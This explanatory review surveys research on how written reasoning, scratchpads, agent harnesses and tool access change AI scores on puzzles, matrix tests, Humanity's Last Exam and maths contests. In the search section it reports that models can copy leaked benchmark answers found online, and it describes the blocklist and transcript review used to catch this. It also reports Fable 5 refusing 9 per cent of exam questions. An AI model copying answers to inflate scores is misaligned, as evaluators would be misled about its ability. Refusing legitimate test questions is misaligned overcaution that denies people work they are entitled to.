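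When reasoning in writing, GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of puzzles at depth 10, 34 per cent at depth 30 and fewer than 10 per cent beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy crosses 50 per cent the deterministic horizon. It was 22 for GPT-4o and between 19 and 31 across the models. The usable depth is much smaller when a user needs higher reliability. The formula fitted to GPT-4o's results predicts 95 per cent accuracy only up to about two steps.

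That formula lets the error rate rise along the chain:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε(d) is the chance of an error at step d, ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ sets how fast the error rate rises, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier work well. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of a run with no errors falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with 34 if the rate stayed at 2 per cent.

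Guo and colleagues attribute the rise in errors to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pick out relevant earlier tokens. As the text grows, attention spreads over more of it, which makes the current state of the puzzle harder to recover. They present this as a limit of the architecture, but their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for the rise itself. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11 per cent of the rise, and they didn't measure the quantity that would have to explain the rest. Training a model on 5,000 ideal solutions improved its accuracy by 0.9 points, which fits an architectural limit, but they tried this on only one model, with eight billion parameters. The longest horizon was 31, for o3-mini, while the larger o3 reached 29. Guo and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's way of reasoning extended its horizon.

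They compared several ways of helping the models on puzzles deeper than 20:

| Condition | Accuracy, or change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 17 to 42 per cent |
| Written reasoning, with encouragement to write more | 0.6 to 1.2 points higher |
| Written reasoning, with the ideal number of steps given | 3.6 to 6.9 points higher |
| Exact puzzle solver available | 76 to 94 per cent |

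The solver finds the whole solution, so a model that uses it only has to pass in the puzzle and copy out the result. Most of the remaining failures happened in those two steps. Guo and colleagues accept that the difference is an upper bound on what delegating to a tool can add.

The researchers also claim that longer reasoning causes the failures on deeper puzzles, but they never made a model answer without reasoning. Deeper puzzles are harder for any method, and encouraging the models to write more didn't reduce their accuracy. The experiment shows that written steps stop being enough on long puzzles, but it doesn't show that they do harm. The horizon of 19 to 31 steps is also specific to tasks in which one wrong step ruins the answer, and it shifts with the wording of the prompt. It is probably too short for current systems, because the newest models in the study date from 2025 and the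 researchers ran the reasoning models at medium effort.

### How much written steps add on different tasks

Early evidence that writing down steps helps models came from prompts and training examples. Li and colleagues credit Nye and colleagues (2021) and Wei and colleagues (2022), among others, with showing that models reason better when their examples include intermediate steps. Kojima and colleagues (2022) got the same effect just by telling a model to think step by step, and other researchers got it even when the reasoning in the examples was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the form of a chain of thought may matter as much as its content, as we would expect if part of the benefit comes from extra sequential computation.

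The benefit of writing down steps depends strongly on the task. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2025) reviewed published comparisons and ran 14 models on 20 data sets, with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning helped substantially only on problems requiring mathematical, logical or algorithmic reasoning. When they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, much of the gain came from carrying out the symbolic steps, which a dedicated solver did better still. On other kinds of question, users could often skip written reasoning and save computation without losing accuracy. Some earlier studies found that written reasoning lowered scores.

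Writing down steps helps when a task has intermediate results to store. In long division, the model can write down the remainder at each step and use it in the next. Naming the capital of Mongolia takes one act of recall, so extra passes through the layers help little. Benchmarks of reasoning therefore select for tasks that benefit from written steps. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine conventional and reasoning models on tasks such as maths, calendar planning and navigation, and found that every task it had chosen could benefit from them.

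### What current models do without writing

Results for the newest models show how quickly the gap can change. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports scores for Astra and the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks with written reasoning suppressed. The last two columns of this table give the largest gap possible given those scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 without written steps | Astra without written steps | Largest possible gap, GPT-5.5 | Largest possible gap, Astra |
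|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 | 16 | 3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 | 36 | 11 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 75 | 69 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 | 97 | 85 |

The actual gaps may be much smaller than these limits, since a model can also fail with reasoning on, so the low limits are the informative ones. A grade-school maths test without written working can understate Astra by at most three points, but it could have understated GPT-5.5 by up to sixteen. The most that writing could add has fallen from 61 points to 23 on competition maths but has hardly changed on sudoku. Newer models therefore still need scratchpads for some tasks, and a correction calculated for one model or subject may be badly wrong for another.

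The researchers also tried to convert the unaided scores into a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Their earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was three minutes. Astra did so well on their existing tests that the same method gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the figure to about 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some of the longer tasks. The objection is fair, because the estimate depends mainly on that assumption. Either way, the horizon grew far faster than the group expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that it would reach seven minutes by 2028.

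The time a person needs for a task isn't a very good guide to what a model can do in one pass. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions that require several facts in succession and told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer immediately. The software reported no reasoning tokens on any run. In one group of questions, the model has to work out which inventor gave a city's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade, and the others replace the name with longer descriptions.

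| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 per cent | 30 per cent |
| As the furthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 per cent | 0 |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 per cent | 4 per cent |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 per cent | 0 |

Astra fails more often as the chain gets longer, even though it very likely knows the fact that each link adds. When some of the facts are obscure, Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five links and Sol's at two or three. He thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra can solve competition problems that take people much longer, so the number of steps that depend on one another seems to matter more than how long a person needs to do them. With only 20 or 50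 runs per question, small differences in the table mean little, but the drop from 100 to 20 per cent is much too large to be chance.

It isn't clear why Astra improved so much. Subramani suspects looping, which news reports say Astra uses, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka credits better training and data for most of Astra's gains. If Pachocki is right, earlier models made poor use of their layers. A model's unaided score can rise a long way before it reaches the limit on sequential steps.

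### Prompting an old model and silencing a new one

Comparing a model with reasoning on and off means different things for different generations of model. GPT-3.5 answered directly by default, so telling it to think step by step added something to its normal way of working, and the gain measured the value of that instruction. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach its current reasoning models to think at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Switching reasoning off therefore removes the conditions these models were trained for.

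The score with reasoning off can then be low because the problem needs more sequential steps than the model can do internally, or because the model is bad at answering in a format that its training rarely rewarded. The gap combines both effects, and the second has little to do with how hard the problem is. Changing the prompt can narrow the gap, so researchers who want to know what a reasoning model can do in a single pass have to work on eliciting that ability too. Without that work, they can underestimate it, as the 12-point gain from filler tokens shows.

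Testers also have to make sure that reasoning is really off. The Astra tests on the 37 benchmarks used a special instruction and the low-effort setting, and a check found no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 samples. Subramani also relied on a count of reasoning tokens and thinks it might be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning at all. If a model still reasons when testers think reasoning is off, its score without writing will be too high and the gap will look smaller than it is.

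More capable models also tend to need less writing for the same result. Raschka reports that Astra reaches a given accuracy with fewer tokens than Sol, and that Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol at similar performance. Similarly, Destefano and colleagues found that more expert Tetris players made fewer exploratory moves. As models improve, a scratchpad therefore helps less on any fixed set of problems, though its advantage can return on problems with longer chains of steps.

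## Do AI models do better on matrix and grid puzzles when they can write, take notes and revise?

Writing helps AI models on only some of these puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, one model nearly doubled its score when it could write out its reasoning. On Raven-style matrices made of text, four models did better with reasoning switched off. Running notes added little on average when the model could already reread everything that had happened. No published study appears to have let a model move the figures of a matrix, as the Dutch students did in the click-and-drag test.

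### Three tests adapted from neuropsychology

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark adapted from three tests of human thinking. It reports results for ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The first test uses Raven-style matrices. In 140 of them, the cells are pictures, and the model picks the missing one from eight options. In another 200, the cells are strings of characters that follow rules such as "the number of vowels is even" or "each string is two characters longer than the last". The model either picks from eight strings or writes its own, and any string that satisfies the rules counts as correct.

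The second is a search task. The model opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden counter, which then moves to a box that has never held it. To search well, the model has to keep track of which boxes have held the counter and which are empty. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of counter. The score is the share of counters found multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors, such as reopening a box known to be empty. A model that finds every counter but makes avoidable errors on 8 of 80 guesses scores 0.9.

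In the third, the model matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. It learns only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning after five correct choices in a row. The model's score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took, and its overall score is the average over all the rules.

The human comparison groups were small, with eleven people taking the search and card-sorting tasks and nine taking the text matrices. Those nine answered 15 matrices in each format, averaging 43 per cent on multiple choice and 44 per cent when writing their own answers. With so few people, the true human average on multiple choice could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 56 per cent, a range that includes GPT-5's 54 per cent. The human average for the picture matrices, 81 per cent, came from published data. Qwen3-VL did best of the models on these,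 with 49 per cent, and GPT-5 got 28 per cent.

### Switching reasoning off

Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores with and without reasoning for the four models that allowed both. On the multiple-choice text matrices, turning reasoning off produced what they call a large and consistent gain (p = 0.021). Turning it off made no significant difference when models wrote their own strings (p = 0.83) or chose among pictures (p = 0.173). The researchers think long reasoning gives the seven wrong options more chances to mislead the model.

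Some of the gain may also come from models finishing more answers rather than giving better ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast reasoned for so long on the matrices that they exhausted their output limits, and a model that stops before answering gets no credit for a puzzle it might have solved. The researchers therefore switched off these models' reasoning in the main comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so they told it not to reason, but some hidden reasoning may have remained. The evidence is also weaker than the p value suggests, because this was one of three comparisons. Multiplying the p value by three to correct for this gives 0.063.

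The direction of the result is still plausible, since *VisualPuzzles* (2025), a benchmark of puzzles that need little specialist knowledge, found that "thinking" modes helped inconsistently across models and puzzle types.

The researchers also gave all ten models a list of common patterns, such as three values each appearing once in every row. These hints had no significant effect in any format (p = 0.177, 0.45 and 0.666). Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty lies in the abstract reasoning itself, because knowing which patterns to look for didn't help. The hints gave the models information but no workspace, so this result is little evidence about offloading.

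### Notes that repeat the conversation

In the search and card-sorting tasks, software wrote notes for the model. On every turn of the search task, the notes listed which boxes had held each counter and which the model had opened. The notes' average effect was not significant on the hard text version (p = 0.161) or on the easy version with pictures and text (p = 0.842).

The researchers expected this because the model doesn't need notes to keep track of its moves and their results. The software sends it the full record on every turn, while a person taking the standard test has to remember it. When people could see the same record, their search scores rose from 0.900 to 0.981. All of them found the task much easier with the record, and they blamed most of their errors without it on forgetting which boxes they had opened. The same eleven people took both versions, so practice could account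 for some of the rise.

Even without notes, the models were still offloading, because they had a complete written record. The comparison therefore measures only what a tidier summary adds to that record. This effect varied widely across the eight models that had room to improve on the hard text version. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already had perfect scores.

| Model | Search score without notes | With notes | Change |
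|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.994 | 0.964 | −0.030 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 | 0.973 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.965 | −0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.826 | −0.040 |
| o4-mini | 0.811 | 0.935 | +0.124 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.760 | 0.782 | +0.022 |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.574 | 0.803 | +0.229 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.536 | 0.851 | +0.315 |

Models gained 0.074 on average with notes, almost as much as the 0.081 that people gained from seeing the history. The models' gain isn't statistically significant because the models differ so much, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.19. The four strongest models in the table all did slightly worse with notes, while the four weakest all did better. Some of the weak models' improvement may be luck, because each score averages only three runs, GLM 4.6V's runs varied very widely, and a model that happened to do badly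 the first time will tend to do better the second. The researchers' explanation fits the stronger models well, but weaker ones may benefit from a summary even when they can see the full record.

Notes can also confuse the model. In one run, the notes read "Opened boxes: 12", and the model spent part of its reasoning working out whether that meant twelve boxes or box number 12.

Most models failed on the version with pictures and text because they chose coordinates where there was no box, a problem that notes couldn't fix. Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake on an average of 39 of its 59 guesses.

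Notes came closest to a significant benefit on the hard card-sorting task with pictures (p = 0.052). Haznitrama and colleagues say this is because the notes contain the model's current guess at the rule, which the history doesn't. The notes recorded, for instance, that the last choice matched the given card in colour and was correct, which the model would otherwise have to work out from an earlier picture. So the software did some of the model's work as well as storing its results. People also gained less from the history here (0.782 to 0.838) than on the search task, because they still had to infer the rule.

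The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the task, while models struggle to use information they already have. Their main example is GPT-5, which scored 0.631 on the hard search task with pictures alone and 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures. That gap could equally come from difficulty reading pictures, since GPT-5 made no errors on text alone.

### Longer matrices and larger numbers

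The search and card-sorting tasks test many short decisions. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tests what written reasoning adds as a single matrix grows. It describes matrices to models as lists of numbers, and widens the rows from three cells to ten and the range of values from 10 to 1,000. GPT-4, which doesn't reason at length before answering, wrote about 21 tokens per answer, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands.

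| Model | Arithmetic rules, small matrix | Arithmetic rules, large matrix | Whole puzzle, small matrix | Whole puzzle, large matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, attributes together | 27.2 | 1.1 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, attributes separately | 73.6 | 8.4 | 93.2 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 74.4 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.1 | 60.1 | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8 | 65.8 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

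The arithmetic columns give the percentage of correct predictions for attributes that follow an adding or subtracting rule. On the large matrices, R1 beat the better GPT-4 set-up by 57 points on these rules but by only 6 on whole puzzles. Most of the puzzles evidently contain no arithmetic rule, because GPT-4 solved 74 per cent of them while getting nearly all the arithmetic wrong. The size of R1's advantage on whole puzzles therefore depends heavily on how many of them the tester includes with arithmetic rules and how many without.

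GPT-4 also did better on small matrices when the researchers asked about each attribute separately. Similarly, Duncan and colleagues found that people with low fluid intelligence did much better on matrices already split into parts. Splitting the problem barely helped GPT-4 on large matrices, where each part was still a long sum that it had to do without writing.

These comparisons involve different models with different training, so they don't isolate the effect of writing. The two o3-mini rows come closer to doing so. Higher effort raised the score on small matrices by six points. On large ones, it increased the output from about 7,200 tokens to 19,400 without raising the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots models at different reasoning levels and notes that gains typically level off as reasoning increases. Models may also write far more than a puzzle needs. *ARC Prize 2025*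 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Google's Deep Think mode used 138,000 on the same task.

Camposampiero and colleagues then made the large matrices noisy. They added ten irrelevant attributes with random values and replaced exact values with probabilities to simulate seeing the figures unclearly. Neither change alone lowered a model's score by more than 20 points. Together they cut o3-mini's score from 81 to 17 per cent and R1's from 83 to 23 per cent. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent. o3-mini's score fell even though it wrote two and a half times as much as before.

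### Taking the scratchpad out of a harness

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the same 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, changing only how the model could work on them. They switched off its built-in reasoning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

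Their main harness works in two stages. First, five copies of the model, called explorers, study the examples, take notes and summarise what they find. Then five more copies, called definers, read the summaries and each write a program that carries out the rule. The definers have a "think" tool, a private scratchpad they can use before committing to a program. The harness runs the programs on the examples, ranks them by how many they get right, and submits the two best distinct answers.

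| System | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 15.5 per cent | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, then answer | 30.0 per cent | $0.004 |
| Two-stage harness without the definers' scratchpad | 51.75 per cent | $0.17 |
| Two-stage harness without revision | 56.75 per cent | up to $0.25 |
| Full two-stage harness | 57.5 per cent | $0.25 |
| Harness that can send for new ideas | 67.25 per cent | $0.62 |

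The first two systems had one attempt at each task and the others had two. With one attempt, the full two-stage harness solved 54.75 per cent of the tasks.

The first step in the table best isolates the effect of writing, because the two systems are the same except that one has a field for reasoning before the answer and an instruction to use it. That system scored 14.5 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 9.75 to 19.25).

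Removing the definers' scratchpad lowered performance by only 5.75 points (interval 2.5 to 9), but the system still had other places to write. The explorers kept their scratchpads, their written summaries still reached the definers, and the definers could still give their reasoning when they submitted a program. Moghe and Chin couldn't tell whether the scratchpad helped by allowing more tokens or by separating rough work from the answer.

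Revision contributed even less. A definer whose program worked on at least half the examples, but not all, could see where the program had failed and try once more. Removing this option lowered the score by 0.75 points, and the interval includes zero. Moghe and Chin suggest that choosing the best of five programs already provides most of the benefit revision could add.

Another kind of revision helped much more, adding 9.75 points. In the last system, a definer that was stuck could send two new explorers to look for a different rule, telling them what it had already ruled out. This system solved 45 tasks that the two-stage harness didn't, and in 31 of them the winning definer had sent out new explorers. Correcting the details of a program helps little when the idea behind it is wrong, and wrong ideas also stopped many people from solving matchstick puzzles by hand.

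The differences between the overall percentages are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The public tasks may have been in the model's training data, and Moghe and Chin chose the harness settings using the same 400 tasks they report results on. They repeated the main comparison with another model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 tasks and found the same order, with scores of 17, 28, 48 and 55 per cent.

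### The missing click-and-drag experiment

Several projects resemble the student experiment, but none compares movable and fixed versions of the same Raven puzzle. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026), models had to assemble four scattered pieces into a picture, but the finished picture was on display, so there was no rule to infer. *iVISPAR* (2025) tests spatial planning with a sliding-tile puzzle. *ARCLE* (2024) lets trained agents edit ARC grids with the same operations that people use on a website. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) has models draw the missing cell of a matrix, much as Duncan and colleagues had people do. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model acts on a changing grid but must also discover the rules by playing.

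Models may also use movable pieces differently than students do. *TIR-Bench* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 solving a jigsaw. The model compared pieces by eye for nearly 55 rounds without success. It then wrote a program that tried arrangements and measured how well the pieces fitted, and found the answer after more than 36,000 attempts. Any test of whether moving pieces helps a model think would have to rule out this kind of brute-force search.

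A test of whether a workspace helps would also have to separate the effect of choosing a move from the effect of seeing its result. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained a small vision model to zoom in on parts of images. One version saw the enlarged images, and the other got only a message that the software had skipped the output. The version that got only the message scored 1.4 points higher on average across six benchmarks, so stating where to look and what to look for seems to have been enough. Before this training, access to the tools lowered the model's score on a visual search test from 81 to 63 per cent, so an unfamiliar interface can hide any benefit from a workspace.

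An experiment that accounted for these problems would test each model on the same new matrices under five conditions. The matrices should be new because existing sets and their solutions are online, as Camposampiero and colleagues point out.

| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Fixed grid, immediate answer | Unaided performance |
| Fixed grid, written reasoning | The gain from writing |
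| Movable figures, starting in their correct places | The gain from a workspace alone |
| Movable figures, starting out of order | The workspace plus the work of finding the arrangement, as in the student test |
| Movable figures in their correct places, with no picture after each move | Whether seeing the result matters |

Running the last three conditions with and without written reasoning would show whether moving figures adds anything beyond what writing provides. Models should first practice with the interface, then have a limited number of moves and not be allowed to use code.

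The experiment would need many more puzzles than the students' 11. Suppose a workspace changes whether the model is right on one puzzle in five and raises its accuracy by five percentage points overall. The experiment would need about 620 matrices to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance threshold. With NeuroCognition's 140 picture matrices, it could detect only gains of about ten points or more with the same reliability.

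Such an experiment could show whether movable figures raise a model's score, but reproducing the student result, that the movable version predicted grades better, would be hard. The equivalent for models is a correlation between matrix scores and scores on other tests, with each model counted as one test-taker. Haznitrama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between picture matrices and ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, but they tested only six models, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.99. The student study pooled data from 495 people to distinguish its two correlations. Researchers have far fewer distinct models to test, and many of those come from the same few companies.

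## How much do code execution and search add?

A scratchpad lets a model record its own work, while a tool can also provide new information, such as the output of a program or the text of a web page. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, tools raised the scores of four leading 2026 models by 5 to 11 percentage points. On other tests, the effect of tool access has ranged from a loss of 57 points to a gain of 58.

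### A program in the middle of an answer

To call a tool, the model writes a program or a search query as ordinary text, in a format that the harness recognises. The harness pauses the model and runs the search or program, using a sandbox for programs (a closed-off computer where a faulty program can do no harm). It adds the output to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and the model either makes another call or answers.

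Suppose a model has to find the sum of the digits of 2¹⁰⁰. It writes a line of Python that turns the number into text and adds up the characters. The sandbox returns an error because Python can't sum characters. The model reads the error and changes the line to convert each character back into a number first. This time the sandbox returns 115, and the model gives that as its answer. Without Python, it would have to work out a 31-digit number by repeated doubling, and one mistake could make the total wrong.

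Search follows the same cycle. The search engine returns titles and short extracts, the model picks one, and another tool fetches the page.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, describe the state of this loop as (x, H, E), where x is the question, H is everything in the text so far and E is the state of the sandbox. After the model takes an action a and the sandbox returns an output o, the next state is

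(x, H ⊕ a ⊕ o, E′)

where ⊕ means "add to the end" and E′ is the updated sandbox. Their sandbox keeps its variables between calls, so a model can build a long table at its third call and use it at its tenth without ever writing it out. The no-tools setting is the special case in which the model may write only ordinary text.

Whether code execution helps can depend on when the model uses it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two models use Burnside's lemma, which counts the distinct arrangements of an object by averaging the number of arrangements that each of its symmetries leaves unchanged. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, worked in text and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which had to be wrong because a count can't be a fraction. It then wrote its only program, which repeated its mistaken assumption about reflections and silently dropped the fraction, and it answered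 75. A version of the same model with further training in Python computed the intermediate results in the sandbox as it worked and reached the correct answer, 88.

### The same model with and without tools

Developers often publish scores for the same model with and without tools. R&D World (2026) collected four such pairs for Humanity's Last Exam from the developers' own documents, including the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives pairs for BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and for the Chartography benchmark. Mowshowitz's earlier *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covers GDP.pdf, a set of 100 real-world requests about PDF documents.

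| Model | Test | Published | Without tools | With tools | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | By June 2026 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Humanity's Last Exam | June 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 per cent |
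| Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | June 2026 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13 per cent |
| Best earlier Claude | BenchCAD 2.1 | By November 2026 | 49 | 65 | 16 | 31 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | BenchCAD 2.1 | November 2026 | 75 | 83 | 8 | 32 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chartography | By November 2026 | 64 | 89 | 25 | 69 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Chartography | November 2026 | 73 | 92 | 19 | 70 per cent |
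| Claude Fable 5 | GDP.pdf | June 2026 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 57.8 | 82 per cent |

Within each test, the models with higher unaided scores gained fewer points. On BenchCAD and Chartography, this is what we would expect if tools fix a constant share of a model's errors, because a better model makes fewer errors to fix. The share varies widely between tests, with tools fixing about one error in six on Humanity's Last Exam and more than four in five on GDP.pdf. Many errors on the exam probably come from a poor understanding of the subject, which a quick search won't fix, whereas some of the difficulty of GDP.pdf may come from extracting text and tables from a file. On GDP.pdf, an internal harness raised Fable 5's score to 72.7 per cent, and adding Python tools raised it to 87.6.

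The measured improvement from one model to another can also depend on whether they have tools. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trailed it by 0.2 with them. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the two models were level with tools. On Chartography, Fable 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5 by nine points without tools but only three with them.

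A score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had tools. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *全球最强 AI 模型*, puts Fable 5.2 at 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2, but doesn't say whether either model had them. Tools fixed 13 to 18 per cent of errors for the four models in the table that took the exam. If the same holds for Fable 5.2, a score of 74.2 with tools would mean 68 to 70 without them, and a score of 74.2 without tools would mean 78 or 79 with them. These are guesses based on earlier models, and Fable 5.2's scores on the other two tests suggest only that the share of errors fixed by tools changes slowly from one Claude model to the next.

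The comparison between companies also depends on whether each model had tools. If Fable 5.2 had them and Astra didn't, some of the 17-point lead would come from the search engine and the interpreter.

### When a search finds the answer

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, says that in the "with tools" test the model could search the web, fetch pages, run code and call tools from inside its programs. The harness compacted the text every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of three million. The 7.9-point gain therefore combines the effects of search, code and possibly a larger token budget, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

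Search also creates a problem that a Python interpreter doesn't. People discuss the questions in a public benchmark online, sometimes with the answers. A model that comes across such a page during the test can copy the answer, which raises its score without making it any more useful on a new question. (A model that memorised the answers in training has the same advantage on a static test.)

When the gain is small, a few leaked answers could account for much of it. Mythos 5's gain of 5.5 points amounts to about 138 of the 2,500 questions, so leaked answers to 138 questions it would otherwise have got wrong would explain the entire gain. If leaks were just as likely for questions the model could already solve, 59 per cent of them would be for questions it would have got right anyway, and it would take about 335 leaked answers to explain the gain.

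Anthropic blocked Mythos Preview's search and page-fetching tools from accessing websites known to discuss the exam. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read every transcript and flagged any in which Mythos Preview seemed to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. These checks make it unlikely that leaks explain most of the gain, but the blocklist covers only known sites, and the reviewing model can miss cases. Marking a copied answer wrong can also understate Mythos Preview's score, since it might have solved the question without the page.

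It isn't always obvious what should count as a leak. A page that reprints the question with its solution clearly counts. But a human expert would consult the journal article from which the question-writer took a fact, and a model that finds the article and applies it correctly has done useful research. Some benchmarks measure little besides this kind of research. BrowseComp asks for obscure facts that take persistent browsing to find, so a score without search would mean little. R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0 per cent on BrowseComp when one copy of the model worked alone and 93.3 per cent when several worked together, so the difference measures the effect of using several copies.

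Other settings can change a score as much as tools do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an outside test in which Fable 5 scored 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and refused 9 per cent of the questions. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 got 58 per cent of the questions it attempted, close to the 59.0 that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 without tools. Refusals could then explain a six-point difference, slightly more than the gain from tools. The effect is larger on the science test GPQA Diamond, where Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures.

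### Competition maths with Python alone

Tests that allow Python but no search avoid most problems with leaks. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained two open Qwen3 reasoning models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, to mix Python with their written reasoning. They tested the resulting models, TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B, on five sets of competition problems. One set comes from AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, and another from HMMT, a university-run tournament. The other three are harder or draw on olympiad problems. Each model attempted the questions repeatedly, with up to 80,000 tokens and 128 Python calls per attempt.

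| Test | 4B, no Python | 4B, Python | Share of errors removed | 30B, no Python | 30B, Python | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 84 per cent | 89.2 | 99.2 | 93 per cent |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 54 per cent | 81.7 | 92.5 | 59 per cent |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 | 31 per cent | 71.0 | 82.5 | 40 per cent |
| IMOAnswerBench | 61.0 | 68.9 | 20 per cent | 72.3 | 80.3 | 29 per cent |
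| APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 9 per cent | 0.0 | 16.7 | 17 per cent |

The AIME results show how an easy test hides gains. Python added 17.5 points to the small model's score and 10.0 to the large one's, but the large model had only 10.8 points left to gain. Over eight attempts at each of the 30 questions, its wrong answers fell from 26 to 2. On IMOAnswerBench, where both models had plenty of room to improve, the gains were almost identical (7.9 and 8.0 points). GPQA Diamond now has the same problem as AIME. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic considers it saturated, with Fable 5 scoring 94 per cent.

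A very hard test can also hide differences. TRICE-30B solved no APEX problems without Python, so its unaided score can't show how close it came to solving any. The 16.7-point gain is less certain than the others because the APEX scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests they come from few attempts.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues report larger average improvements than the table implies, 14.0 points for the 4B model and 14.8 for the 30B. Those figures compare the trained models using Python with the original Qwen3 models without it, so they combine the effects of training and Python. Training raised the models' average scores without Python by 3.5 and 5.7 points, and Python added another 10.5 and 9.1.

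On BeyondAIME, TRICE-30B scored 71.0 per cent without Python and 82.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scored 76.8 per cent without tools, so TRICE-30B ranks below it on the static test but above it when only TRICE-30B can use Python.

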